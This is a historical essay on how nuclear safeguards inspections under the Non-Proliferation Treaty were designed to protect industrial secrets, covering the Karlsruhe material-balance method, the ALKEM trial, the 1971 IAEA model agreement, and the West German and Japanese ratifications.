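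Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, another of the five, applied the same idea to the whole fuel cycle. He wanted to divide it into building blocks and leave the industrial activity and proprietary information inside each block undisturbed. Inspectors could also check the blocks against one another, since one plant's shipment is the next plant's receipt. If a fuel plant records shipping 50 kg of plutonium and the reactor receives 45 kg, inspectors can see the discrepancy without looking inside either. But two plants under the same government could agree on a false figure, so inspectors still need some measurements of their own.

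Imai doubted that occasional visits by inspectors were even the most reliable source of information. Häfele's group agreed, and wanted tamper-proof instruments to gradually replace them. This proposal answered the question Stoltenberg had put to Foster in 1967.

Seals and cameras belong to what safeguards officials call containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, containers and seals that keep material in its recorded location, and surveillance means watching for unreported movements. If inspectors find a seal intact, they can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it, though the seal does not stop anyone from opening a store. The Karlsruhe group ranked containment first, flow measurement next and stock-taking last. The model agreement, published as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), instead made accountancy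 the fundamental measure and containment and surveillance complementary ones. An operator with secrets would probably have preferred the Karlsruhe order, since checking that a door is still sealed reveals less about a plant than weighing the material that passes through it.

### A worked balance

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 495 kg and ends with a measured stock of 104 kg. The material unaccounted for is (100 + 500) − (495 + 104) = 1 kg.

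Whether that kilogram matters depends on how good the measurements are. Suppose their combined uncertainty is 1.5 kg (one standard deviation). If nothing is missing, about two-thirds of balances will fall within 1.5 kg of zero, so a result of 1 kg is unremarkable. If the inspectors raise an alarm at three standard deviations, or 4.5 kg, an honest operator would trigger it about once in 700 balances.

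The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, including losses in manufacture. If somebody had removed 8 kg from this plant, the closing stock would have been 96 kg and the material unaccounted for 9 kg, six times the uncertainty. Measurements would vary, but the alarm would detect about 99 in 100 such thefts.

If the plant is ten times larger and the relative error stays the same, the uncertainty grows to 15 kg and the alarm level to 45 kg. A loss of 8 kg shifts the expected result by only about half a standard deviation and would trigger the alarm less than once in a hundred times. Inspectors could lower the alarm level to 8 kg, which would give them an even chance of detecting the theft. But they would also raise a false alarm on three in ten balances when nothing had been taken, which no government would tolerate for long.

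Gmelin and colleagues wanted the safeguards authorities to limit their demands on operators by fixing a target in advance. Operators would have to close the material balance within a set percentage at a set level of confidence, for which they suggested 2 per cent and 95 per cent only as an illustration. A percentage is a poor yardstick for plutonium, since 2 per cent of 500 kg is 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. By November 1968 Häfele's group was choosing instruments to bring the uncertainty in a year's throughput to 10 kg of plutonium, a target that was at least set as a mass rather than a percentage.

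The same group simulated a reprocessing plant and found that uncertainty grew with throughput, but less than proportionally. With the feed measured to 1 per cent, the range of uncertainty rose from 1.37 kg for 132 kg of plutonium to 6.81 kg for 1,050 kg.

Gupta, Gmelin and colleagues were much more optimistic in *Safeguards Measures and Efforts in Conceptual Fabrication Plants for Uranium and Plutonium* (1969). For a future plant handling 11,600 kg of plutonium a year, they calculated a standard deviation of only 1.46 kg, or about 0.013 per cent, even though their instrument would measure each item to within 0.4 per cent. They explained that a year's work involves many measurements. Random errors partly cancel, so the relative error of a total shrinks with the square root of the number of items, and about 1,000 independent measurements would produce the improvement they calculated.

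The calculation is correct for random errors, but errors in the same direction do not cancel. If the instrument read 0.1 per cent too low on every item leaving the plant, the year's balance would be off by 11.6 kg, however many items it measured. Measuring the feed with the same instrument would remove most of this error. But Gupta and colleagues also considered saving money by accepting the supplier's figures for the feed, which would leave the error in place.

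Inspectors at a very large plant have other ways to improve the balance. They can ask for more frequent stock-taking, which interrupts production, or they can divide the plant into smaller areas and measure what passes between them. Gmelin and colleagues treated the distance between strategic points as the quantity a designer could adjust. They would start with the entrances and exits and add points inside only where the target required it. But every added point brings the inspectors closer to the process, so making the balance more sensitive this way makes secrets harder to protect. The conflict is strongest in the big plutonium plants that West Germany and Japan expected to build.

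### The trial at ALKEM

Häfele's group tested the method in 1968 at ALKEM, a commercial plutonium fuel plant on the Karlsruhe site. The plant made 186 fuel pins from about 200 kg of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide. The researchers, acting as inspectors, worked at four strategic points: the plutonium store with its weighing box, the final check on the fuel pellets, an instrument that measured the heat from the plutonium in finished pins, and the waste analysis room. The group had asked the owner to secretly withdraw some plutonium during the run.

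The inspectors measured about 5,070 grams of plutonium going in and 48 grams less coming out, with a standard deviation of 8 grams. The owner had taken 42 grams, and from their measurements the inspectors could state with 95 per cent probability that at least 35 grams were missing.

This was a real success for a method barely a year old, although luck helped a little. The group calculated that if an owner took 42 grams, inspectors had only a 31 per cent chance of so strong a finding, but a 91 per cent chance of being able to declare at least 10 grams missing with the same confidence.

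The trial was also very small. Its uncertainty was about 0.16 per cent of the plutonium processed. The same percentage at the 11,600 kg plant would be more than 18 kg, so the ALKEM result does not by itself show that inspectors could find a missing significant quantity there.

The trial did not keep inspectors out of the production areas either. ALKEM had not designed its building with strategic points in mind, and safeguards staff had to enter the rooms where the plant made ceramic and pellets. They also escorted plutonium from the store to the weighing box and watched the plant being cleaned before and after the run. Measuring the pellets took more than half of the 905 hours of work. The group expected to save most of that time by measuring only the finished pins.

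The better remedy was to design the plant around the inspection. In the three fuel plants that Gupta and colleagues sketched in 1969, all material enters and leaves through one or two areas, where the measuring instruments stand. Electrical signals show whether anyone has opened an emergency exit. In one of the plutonium plants, staff leave through a lock that can detect less than a gram of plutonium on a person. One inspector could cover each of the two smaller plants, and two or three could cover the largest. On-site safeguards work would cost less than 1 per cent of the cost of making the fuel.

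One of the paper's authors worked for ALKEM, which was already building one of the three plants at Hanau. The design is somewhat more credible because an operator was prepared to build it, but this also means that a company with an interest in light inspection helped to estimate how much inspection was enough. The IAEA relied on the same circle of experts when it contracted the Karlsruhe institute to do the work that Hagen, Nentwich and colleagues (1970) reported in *Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant*.

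### A box inside the box

Sometimes the natural place to measure is right beside the machine that the owner wants to hide. Under the model agreement, if a state asks, the IAEA may set up a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information.

Suppose a fuel plant has a secret way of pressing and baking its pellets. The operator brings 50 kg of plutonium in powder to one side of the closed area, where inspectors weigh and sample it. Later 46 kg comes out in good pellets and 3.9 kg as scrap, and the operator shows that the equipment is empty. The inspectors can account for all but 0.1 kg without seeing the press or the furnace.

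The state can ask for such an area but cannot simply impose it, because the agreement says that one "may be established". The agreement also defines every material balance area as one whose stock can be determined when necessary, so an owner cannot close off a step and leave an unknown amount of plutonium inside it.

A special area also has a drawback for the owner, because it hides the equipment but may reveal how well it performs. In the example, anyone who sees the figures can work out that the secret step turns 92 per cent of its feed into good pellets. A boundary around the whole plant would have hidden that figure in the total. The owner therefore has to decide whether the equipment or its performance is worth more to a competitor. Enrichment plants are a harder case because the machine itself is the secret.

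### What could a rival still learn?

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, told the same November 1968 meeting that inspectors were unlikely to need commercially secret design details or the choice of materials for important components. This is fair about machinery. An inspector at a strategic point need not learn a furnace's temperature or the recipe for a powder. Gmelin and colleagues gave the example of the chemical treatment that changes plutonium's valence (its chemical charge state) during reprocessing. The general technology was known, but a particular operator's method had commercial value.

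The flow data reveal more. Under the model agreement, the records give the weight of nuclear material in each batch, its isotopic composition where appropriate, the date of each movement, and where the batch came from or went. The state's reports to the IAEA also include notes on the plant's expected operating programme. For larger exports, the state normally notifies the agency at least two weeks before the operator prepares the material for shipping, and names the destination country.

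A rival who obtained these records could learn the plant's output and customers, and also how the business was developing. The dates show when the plant is busy and when it is idle. The isotopic composition suggests what kind of reactor the fuel is for. A run of small batches followed by large ones probably means that a new product has gone from testing into production.

Yield is perhaps the most valuable of these inferences. It can be read directly from the published results of the ALKEM trial, in which about 83 per cent of the plutonium ended up in pellets, 13 per cent in scrap and 2.5 per cent in waste. Gupta and colleagues considered a scrap rate of 20 per cent extremely undesirable, because it cuts the plant's real output by the same proportion. A competitor with the trial figures could estimate how close ALKEM was to making fuel cheaply, although a single experimental run may not have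 been typical.

Gmelin and colleagues calculated that if the cost of making fuel for a large breeder reactor rose from $100 to $130 a kilogram, the extra expense over the reactor's life would be equivalent to paying $8.6 million at the start. Competing bids for such a reactor were around $100 million and could not usually differ by more than about $5 million. A rival who estimated a manufacturer's costs from its yield might therefore be able to underbid it.

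Plant design can hide some of this. In the plants Gupta and colleagues describe, much of the scrap goes back into the process without crossing the boundary, so it never appears in the accounts. But this scrap adds to the material inside the plant, which inspectors can verify only at the next stock-taking.

Samples could also reveal secrets, since inspectors may obtain duplicates of those taken for the plant's nuclear material accounts. A laboratory that received a finished pellet could study its density and structure as well as its plutonium content. A customer who had bought the fuel could do the same, so this matters most for experimental fuel not yet on sale.

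### What the method takes for granted

All of this works only if the state has declared its material. The accounts begin with the state's own report of what it has, so they cannot show the loss of plutonium that was never reported. Ozga points out that the treaty's safeguards were not meant to verify that a state had no clandestine activities. Iraq later ran a covert weapons programme partly near its safeguarded research, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995).

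The boundary must also be complete. Gmelin and colleagues thought that inspectors could confirm this once, early in a plant's construction, by checking that fuel had only one way in and one way out. They considered whether an operator might build a hidden production line inside the boundary. They argued that its product would eventually have to leave the building, but admitted that this argument might not have much practical importance. They preferred to keep each safeguarded plant small and specialized, and would not have treated a whole national laboratory as one box. Such precautions are necessary when inspectors cannot walk through the building to check it.

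Finally, the measurements must be authentic. The instruments stand in the owner's building, and in the Karlsruhe designs the owner uses them too. An operator who can make a detector read 50 kg when only 42 kg passes will show a perfect balance despite the missing 8 kg. The ALKEM trial did not test this, since the owner removed plutonium but left the instruments alone. None of the three measuring methods used there was tamper-proof. The researchers thought that with more work they could make the heat-measuring instrument and the waste counter tamper-proof, and in 1968 they had estimated that developing tamper-proof instruments would take four or five years. In 1971 Kratzer still listed such instruments among the improvements that would reduce the need for inspectors.

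## What did the 1971 model agreement promise, and why did both countries then ratify?

The Karlsruhe group had worked out how inspectors could follow nuclear material from a few places in a plant, but no rule yet limited inspectors to those places. In April 1970, a month after the NPT came into force, the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee to advise it on the agreements that Article III required. West Germany and Japan had signed the treaty by then but were holding back ratification until they saw the terms.

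### Ten months in Vienna

The committee was open to every member of the agency. It held 82 sessions between June 1970 and 10 March 1971, usually with 40 to 50 states attending. *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016) gives much the same figures from the archives.

Werner Ungerer, who represented West Germany in Vienna, described four groups of states. States with little nuclear industry that had already ratified wanted a quick result because they faced a treaty deadline, and some of their allies would have kept the IAEA's existing rules. States with large industries had signed but would not ratify until the safeguards satisfied them. Some of these belonged to no regional body like Euratom and wanted the same treatment as its members. Ungerer did not name them, but this was Japan's position. Finally, states that had stayed out of the treaty did not want to pay for inspecting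 those inside it.

The industrial states had more bargaining power because the small states had already ratified and could no longer use ratification as leverage. A treaty without West Germany and Japan would also have left out two of the countries most able to build a bomb. The dispute over funding was easier to settle. According to Ungerer, the committee in effect held developing countries' contributions to safeguards at their 1971 level.

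Peter Kelly, a British delegate, remembered that the real bargaining moved from the boardroom to the lounge and one or two nearby restaurants. Another delegation once handed him a draft marked "MK:0810", which he took for the drafter's initials and finishing time. The initials fit Myron Kratzer, the American delegate. The next morning the British returned a counter-draft marked "PK:0635". According to the IAEA, the committee reached consensus on every difficult point without a vote.

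Imai, the Japanese power-company official, was less positive about these "ten tedious months". He thought delegates had sometimes agreed on words without agreeing on what they meant, partly because the technical experts ran out of time. As a result, the committee left much to the "subsidiary arrangements", the detailed documents that each state would later negotiate with the agency. An operator could not learn from the model agreement where inspectors would stand in his plant.

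All these men had helped write the text and were describing it in the agency's own magazine, so their praise should carry less weight. But the Soviet governor, I.P. Morokhov, also welcomed the protection of industrial and commercial interests, four years after West German critics had named inspectors from communist countries as the likely spies.

### What the clauses protect

The model agreement has 116 numbered paragraphs. Kratzer acknowledged that the agency's system had long contained the general principles about secrecy and interference. The new terms were mostly more precise. They confined routine inspectors to named places and limited their time.

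Paragraph 4 requires the agency to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development, to avoid "undue interference" in the running of its plants, and to respect prudent management. The agreement does not define "undue", so a manager could not tell from this clause whether inspectors might ask him to stop production for a stock-taking. Paragraph 87 is more specific, saying that inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff, and must ask the operator if they want something done. But if the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay, even if the state objects and the dispute is unresolved.

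Under paragraph 5, the agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organization or person, except that it may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as their duties require. The Board may also publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the states concerned agree.

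The first exception matters to a firm with foreign competitors because some of those competitors' governments sit on the Board. The Board can also report to the UN Security Council and General Assembly if it finds that the agency cannot verify that nothing has been diverted. The model agreement sets no penalty for an inspector who leaks information. A state could claim damages from the agency under international law, but a company has no such claim under the agreement because it is not a party to it.

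Under paragraph 8, the agency may ask for only the minimum information it needs. This still includes a plant's capacity, the flow of material and the general layout of the important equipment that handles it. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to read the documents on the state's premises. A drawing of a new dissolver could stay in West Germany or Japan, as long as inspectors could readily see it again.

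This addresses the worry about who might read the file in Vienna, which a veto on inspectors could not. It doesn't protect a firm from an inspector who remembers what he saw, and a state cannot use it to withhold the drawing altogether. If the two sides disagree about the minimum, the state can take the question to the Board, and either side can take an unresolved dispute to arbitration.

Paragraphs 9 and 85 require the state's consent to each inspector. The Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. If it refuses, or withdraws its acceptance later, the agency must propose an alternative. A government could therefore keep out a former employee of a rival firm if it knew about that job. But if repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board for "appropriate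 action". The state may also have its own people accompany the inspectors, as long as they do not cause delay.

Under paragraph 76 of the model agreement, inspectors on routine inspections may go only to the agreed strategic points and see only the required records. This protection limits what they can observe more than any other. It applies fully only after the subsidiary arrangements have fixed the strategic points. Until then, inspectors checking the state's first report on its nuclear material may go anywhere that the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates such material is present.

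Two of the negotiators gave different accounts of who would choose the strategic points. Ungerer wrote that the state and the IAEA would define them jointly, while Kratzer wrote that the agency would select them. The IAEA's text partly supports both accounts. The agency uses the design information to select the points, but they are recorded in the subsidiary arrangements, which the state must agree to. The agency must also re-examine the design when operating conditions or safeguards technology change, so the points are not permanent.

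The agency need give only 24 hours' notice of routine visits to the most sensitive plants, compared with a week for most others, and it may make some of them without notice. An operator therefore cannot rely on having time to cover up a new machine.

Paragraphs 73 and 77 cover special inspections, which let the agency ask to go beyond the strategic points if it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. Suppose a plant's accounts are 12 kg of plutonium short, and the operator says the material is stuck in a pipe behind a wall. If inspectors are not satisfied, the agency can ask to see the pipe.

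The state must discuss such a request at once, but inspectors need its agreement to go in. If it refuses, the Board can consider the question and either side can demand arbitration. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two have another 30 to choose a chairman, so assembling the tribunal could take two months. The Board can also demand urgent action, which is faster. A state that still refuses risks a report to the Security Council, but IAEA inspectors cannot force their way in, nor can they seek a court order, as the Commission can under Euratom's treaty.

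### How much inspection could a plant receive?

Kelly listed the frequency of inspections among the problems that had seemed insoluble. The committee addressed this by capping the time inspectors could spend on routine work. It measured that time in man-days, defined as one inspector having access to a plant for up to eight hours, and treated 300 man-days as a man-year.

The caps depend on how much material a plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms. This unit gives more weight to material closer to being usable in a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 90 per cent counts as 0.81 and a kilogram at 3 per cent as 0.0009.

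A plant with no more than five effective kilograms receives at most one routine inspection a year. Above that, with E standing for the number of effective kilograms, the annual limits are:

- one-sixth of a man-year for a reactor or a sealed store;
- 30 × √E man-days for other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, but never less than 1.5 man-years;
- one-third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E man-days for everything else.

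| Example | E | Calculation | Cap (man-days a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | Any amount above 5 | 300 ÷ 6 | 50 |
| Fuel plant processing 400 tonnes of uranium at 3 per cent | 360 | 100 + (0.4 × 360) | 244 |
| Plant processing 100 kg of plutonium | 100 | 30 × 10 = 300, so the floor applies | 450 |
| Plant processing 2,500 kg of plutonium | 2,500 | 30 × 50 | 1,500 |
| Plant processing 10,000 kg of plutonium | 10,000 | 30 × 100 | 3,000 |

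The 2,500 kg plant can therefore receive five man-years of inspection, or 1,500 man-days. Keeping one inspector there day and night takes three man-days every 24 hours, or 1,095 a year, which leaves 405 for additional staff. Kratzer was right that the formula permits continuous access at commercial-size plutonium plants. At a plant below 225 kg, where the floor of 450 man-days applies, the agency could cover one eight-hour shift a day and have 85 man-days left over.

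Because of the square root, four times as much plutonium allows only twice as much inspection. The 10,000 kg plant is allowed 0.3 man-days per kilogram, half as many as the 2,500 kg plant. This saves money, but the largest plants are also where measurement errors can most easily hide enough plutonium for a bomb. Still, the ceiling was not tight by the Karlsruhe designers' standards. The 10,000 kg plant's 3,000 man-days allowed eight inspectors every day of the year, and the designers had thought two or three enough for an even bigger plant.

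The change was greater for reactors. For the larger ones, 50 man-days was a reduction from inspection at all times, but it was still far more than the four man-days that two inspectors had needed at Yankee in the United States.

These figures are maximums. The agency must keep inspection to the minimum that works, and it considers how good the state's own accounting is, how independent that system is of the plant operators, and how far the country's nuclear industry depends on others. Kratzer also pointed out that the agency can pool the allowance within each class of plant. A country with ten reactors has 500 man-days, and one reactor might receive far more than 50. The state can ask for consultations if it thinks the agency is concentrating unduly on one plant, but it has no veto.

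The caps do not cover special inspections, and the state and the agency can agree to change the figures if the Board finds the change reasonable. Even without these exceptions, limiting inspection time does little to prevent espionage, since a trained observer may need only one look at a machine. The limits better address complaints about disruption and cost. Imai suspected that the paragraphs on frequency would have been different if the committee had had more time.

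### What Euratom obtained

Ungerer had warned that the model would need adapting for Euratom, whose members had transferred some of their powers to a common authority. Negotiations began in November 1971 and took seven rounds. Seven states, including the new members Denmark and Ireland, signed the resulting agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973, alongside Euratom and the IAEA.

The main text, in the Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973), keeps the model's protections and its inspection formula. The important additions are in a protocol, which divides the work between the two inspectorates. At a German fuel plant, it would go like this:

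1. Euratom collects the operator's reports, checks them and sends the IAEA monthly accounts.
2. The two organizations examine the plant's design together and write a confidential "facility attachment" describing how they will inspect it.
3. They calculate in advance how much time each will spend there. Under normal conditions, the IAEA's figure becomes its actual maximum.
4. Their inspectors arrive together for some of Euratom's inspections. Where watching Euratom's inspectors is enough for the IAEA's purposes, its own inspectors watch.

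The fixed maximum applies only while Euratom supplies the reports and carries out its share of the inspections. IAEA inspectors can also do more than watch if this was arranged beforehand, or if they find it essential and urgent for a reason nobody could have foreseen.

Fischer (1973), in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, explained why the IAEA could manage with so little work of its own. It would lay a "thin" layer of sampling over Euratom's thicker one. If Euratom has results for 100 samples, ten of them false, and the IAEA analyses duplicates of 20 chosen at random, it has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false results. The choice had to be truly random, Fischer noted, because anyone who knew which 20 samples the IAEA would take could falsify the others.

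The arrangement settled the 1967 quarrel over whether IAEA inspectors could enter the Euratom area. They gained entry and kept the right to make independent measurements, but the West German government could tell the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that IAEA inspectors would be present at only some of Euratom's inspections.

Firms with secrets benefited because outsiders spent fewer hours in their plants. The IAEA still received almost as much paperwork, because Euratom had to give it the working papers from joint inspections and reports on all other inspections.

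### The same terms for Japan

As early as 3 February 1970, when Japan signed the NPT, its government announced that in deciding when to ratify, it would consider whether its safeguards agreement put it at a disadvantage, especially compared with the Euratom countries. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal Foreign Ministry paper published by the Wilson Center, describes how the government tried to avoid that disadvantage.

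Japan and the IAEA began talks in 1972 and took care to call them preliminary, because under the treaty an agreement had to be in force within 18 months of the start of formal negotiations. Japan wanted to know the terms before it committed itself. In November 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan by the same methods and with the same workload as Euratom, provided Japan brought its domestic inspections up to the same technical standard.

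Japan and the IAEA signed their agreement on 4 March 1977. Its protocol guarantees Japan treatment "not less favourable" than that of other states or groups, but only while the Japanese system matches theirs in functional independence and technical effectiveness (*Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, text kept by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency). As in Europe, the two inspectorates carry out their inspections simultaneously, and IAEA inspectors observe the Japanese inspections where that is enough.

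Japan's terms were nearly equal to Euratom's. Euratom keeps the fixed maximum on IAEA inspection at a plant by carrying out its own agreed inspection effort, among other conditions. Japan must also achieve its "technical objective" there. If Japanese inspectors worked all the agreed days but failed to get adequate measurements, the IAEA would no longer be bound by the maximum.

Equal treatment meant that Japanese firms would see fewer foreign inspectors, but only because their own government undertook to inspect them thoroughly. Overall, they would not be inspected less. This arrangement suits a company that fears a competitor abroad better than one that dislikes showing its process to any outsider.

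The comparison with Euratom also has a weakness. Fischer explained functional independence as the ability to check a plant operator's accounts impartially, which a national inspectorate can do, but safeguards exist to detect diversion by governments. To divert plutonium, West Germany would have had to deceive or win over inspectors who answered to a community of several states, whereas Japan's inspectors answered to its own government. The IAEA therefore had to rely more on its own measurements in Japan, even where the inspection time was the same.

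### Did these terms bring about ratification?

According to Fischer, the original five Euratom signatories, including West Germany, had made ratification conditional on a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Once they had one, the West German government submitted the treaty and the safeguards agreement to the Bundestag as separate bills with consecutive numbers.

American pressure does not explain West Germany's decision to ratify. President Richard Nixon ordered his officials in 1969 not to push other countries to ratify. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) shows that Washington changed this policy only after India's nuclear test in May 1974, and the West German parliament had approved ratification before that.

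Domestic politics had to change first. Time's *Improving the Atmosphere*, a report on the West German signature, treated the new chancellor Willy Brandt's pledge to sign the treaty as the breakthrough. He signed in November 1969, before the Safeguards Committee had met, so the model agreement's terms cannot explain his signature. Even with those terms, the Bundestag committee that recommended ratification did so by a majority, not unanimously, which fits the earlier American estimate that some opponents would vote against the treaty whatever its terms on inspectors.

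West Germany then waited about a year to complete its ratification, probably because the safeguards agreement could not take effect until all the states concerned had joined the NPT, and Italy was hesitating. According to O'Mahoney, the United States and Canada pressed Italy to ratify, and Canada made uranium supplies conditional on ratification. The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries all deposited their ratifications on 2 May.

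Japan's ratification is harder to explain. Japan reached its understanding with the IAEA by November 1973 but did not ratify until 8 June 1976. The January 1975 paper in the Wilson Center's collection explains part of the delay. Japanese officials still had to turn the understanding into an agreement, and even if the agreement was good, the government would also weigh nuclear disarmament and Japan's security before deciding whether to ratify.

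The paper treats the industrial objection as largely answered. It says the 1971 model fully reflected Japan's position and that NPT safeguards protected industrial secrets better than those already in force. But it was arguing for ratification, which was a reason to judge the model generously. Imai, who had attended the committee's meetings, was more guarded. The paper devotes far more space to fuel, diplomacy and the nuclear option than to industrial espionage.

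Fuel was the most pressing of these, because Japan bought most of its enriched uranium under the American contracts that Washington could cancel. O'Mahoney quotes U. Alexis Johnson, a former American ambassador to Tokyo, as saying he heard in 1974 that the risk of losing this supply was the main argument of the Japanese who favoured ratification. By September 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was telling the Japanese government that ratification would make it easier to export nuclear materials and equipment to Japan. Later that year the main supplier countries met in London, and Japanese industrialists became convinced that future supplies depended on the treaty.

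Kissinger's message reversed an earlier one. He and Nixon had secretly let the Japanese know that the United States did not want them to ratify, because it preferred to keep China unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions. This gave the Japanese government little reason to hurry, however good its safeguards terms were. The Foreign Ministry also listed the American and British offers to accept inspection among the improvements since Japan signed.

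O'Mahoney considers the American pressure crucial to Japan's decision, and the timing supports him. But pressure over fuel alone would not have met the demand for equality that the Japanese government had publicly attached to its signature. The understanding of 1973 removed that obstacle, and the fear of losing fuel then gave Japan a reason to act. Japan ratified almost nine months before signing its safeguards agreement, whereas West Germany ratified two years after signing its own. This suggests that secrecy was no longer the Japanese government's chief worry by 1976.

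## Why did the United States and Britain invite inspectors into their own plants, and what came of it?

Confidentiality rules and limits on access could reduce what a West German or Japanese firm lost through inspection, but the firm would still be at a disadvantage to its American and British competitors, which would lose nothing. The United States and Britain tried to answer that complaint by offering to open their own civilian plants to inspectors.

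The complaint was partly about competition. A firm in Hanau and a firm in Pennsylvania might bid to supply fuel for the same reactor. If inspectors interrupted production and read records only at the Hanau plant, the German firm would bear the cost and risk exposing its trade secrets, while its American rival would not. Inspecting both plants would remove the American firm's advantage, though both firms would then bear the cost and the risk.

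The offer was also meant to show good faith. American officials kept telling their allies that inspection was harmless, and a government that believes this should be willing to be inspected itself. Such an offer is evidence of that belief only if the plants it covers hold secrets that the government's own firms would mind losing.

### A demonstration on American reactors

Well before the NPT negotiations, the United States tried to show good faith. In July 1961 it volunteered to put four of its reactors under IAEA safeguards. Downing (1968) explained in *International Inspections in the U.S.* that the aim was to promote acceptance of the agency's new system. The four were an experimental boiling water reactor, two research reactors at Brookhaven in New York State and a small power station at Piqua, Ohio.

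In 1964 the United States also opened a commercial plant to inspection, the Yankee power station at Rowe, Massachusetts, which produced more than 100 kg of plutonium a year in its fuel. Adrian Fisher told the disarmament conference in Geneva that inspection of the plant would continue "whether or not other states reciprocate", and that safeguards were not "onerous". According to TIME, the main purpose was to draw the Soviet Union into international inspection. The chief Soviet delegate replied only that his side was very sensitive about controls.

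The Atomic Energy Commission's figures, printed with an April 1965 U.S. congressional hearing, total 23 inspections at the five reactors. Inspectors had visited Yankee three times, twice without warning. On the latest visit, a single Argentinian inspector arrived unannounced one morning. American officials usually accompanied the inspectors because they regarded the visits as a demonstration and wanted to see how the work was done, but they sent nobody this time.

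Operators would probably resent surprise visits most, so this is fair evidence that a utility could tolerate reactor inspections. It is weaker evidence about industrial secrets. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the IAEA, told the hearing that nearly all inspections so far had involved research reactors or very small ones. He expected the real test to come over the next four or five years, as large power stations came under the system. Myron Kratzer added that no other country had yet volunteered a reactor, although the United States had asked.

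The inspection at West Valley in the summer of 1967 came closer to what worried the West Germans. Inspectors followed Yankee's spent fuel into a privately owned reprocessing plant, where much of the chemistry took place behind concrete walls five feet thick. The IAEA's *More Experience in Safeguards* puts the team at eleven people of nine nationalities, though Downing counted ten. The IAEA account says the job was entirely different from inspecting a reactor and called for specialists in several disciplines. Such specialists are also the most likely to recognize a valuable process. The American government was therefore taking a risk similar to the one it wanted its allies to take, but it exposed one firm for a few weeks, while the NPT would expose whole industries indefinitely.

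### From a private offer to a public one

By early March 1967, officials in Washington were discussing a much larger step, opening the rest of the American civilian nuclear industry to inspection. With *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fisher sent Rusk a draft message for President Johnson. The draft proposed telling the allies "at a propitious time" that the United States was considering such an offer, to help overcome their fears of industrial espionage and interference with their nuclear programmes. Soundings in Congress had already begun, and the first reactions were favourable. Canadian diplomats had suggested something similar on 27 February, but the idea may already have been circulating in Washington.

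Fisher's covering note dealt separately with Soviet inspectors. Kratzer, just back from talks in West Germany, believed that Bonn would be satisfied with a written assurance that IAEA rules allowed it to refuse Soviet inspectors, and a promise of American support if anyone challenged the refusal. Bonn needed these reassurances because opening American plants to inspection would not keep Soviet inspectors out of West German ones.

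The U.S. Department of State history shows how the offer then reached the allies:

- On 17 March Fisher told the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, that the United States would consider opening a broad range of civilian activities. This depended on agreement on an effective safeguards article and on whether Bonn thought the offer useful.
- On 23 March the Americans asked Britain to join them, in order to persuade countries without nuclear weapons to accept compulsory safeguards.
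- On 17 April Rusk wrote to Brandt that the United States was prepared to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. He sent a similar letter to the Italian foreign minister.
- On 20 April Foster and the British minister Lord Chalfont told the other NATO governments that both countries would make the offer.

The allies therefore knew about the offer more than seven months before the public did. At a meeting on 13 September, Grewe, the West German ambassador to NATO, said that the offer mitigated the discrimination in the American draft of the treaty. The Canadian representative said that his country would reconsider its own objection to discrimination if the United States and Britain made their promise publicly. A private promise would have been little help to a government that had to defend the treaty to its parliament and industry.

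Unlike the Yankee invitation, this offer had conditions. Fisher told the West Germans in April 1967 that the United States would not open its plants unless others accepted the safeguards in the treaty. Rusk wrote in his letter that a public announcement would follow once the United States and the Soviet Union had presented a draft with an effective safeguards article.

In late November the NATO allies were still divided over three versions of Article III, and the American government decided to announce the offer before all of them had replied. On 2 December 1967 Johnson said that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards took effect under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance".

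President Jimmy Carter's *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate* (1978) quotes the main passage of the American offer. The passage mentions privately owned power reactors and the plants that make and reprocess their fuel. It does not mention enrichment, which American officials had told the British in March they would leave out. That omission weakened the offer as a show of good faith, because enrichment was the technology the Americans most wanted to keep secret. Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, made a similar statement on 4 December.

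The Italian president, Giuseppe Saragat, and Brandt both welcomed Johnson's announcement immediately. Fisher hoped that their response would soften the Italian and West German positions on Article III. But on 6 December, according to the U.S. Department of State history, Grewe was still asking for an assurance that safeguards would be "reciprocal and non-discriminatory", and the Italian representative could not support any of the three drafts. The deadlock lasted into the new year.

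The offer may have had more immediate effect in Washington. When State Department officials proposed replacing the article that made inspections compulsory with one that only urged countries to accept them, the arms control agency objected, partly because the president had publicly made the offer. The United States would have found it embarrassing to stop asking other countries to accept inspection after promising to accept it alongside them.

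### What the agreements let the IAEA do

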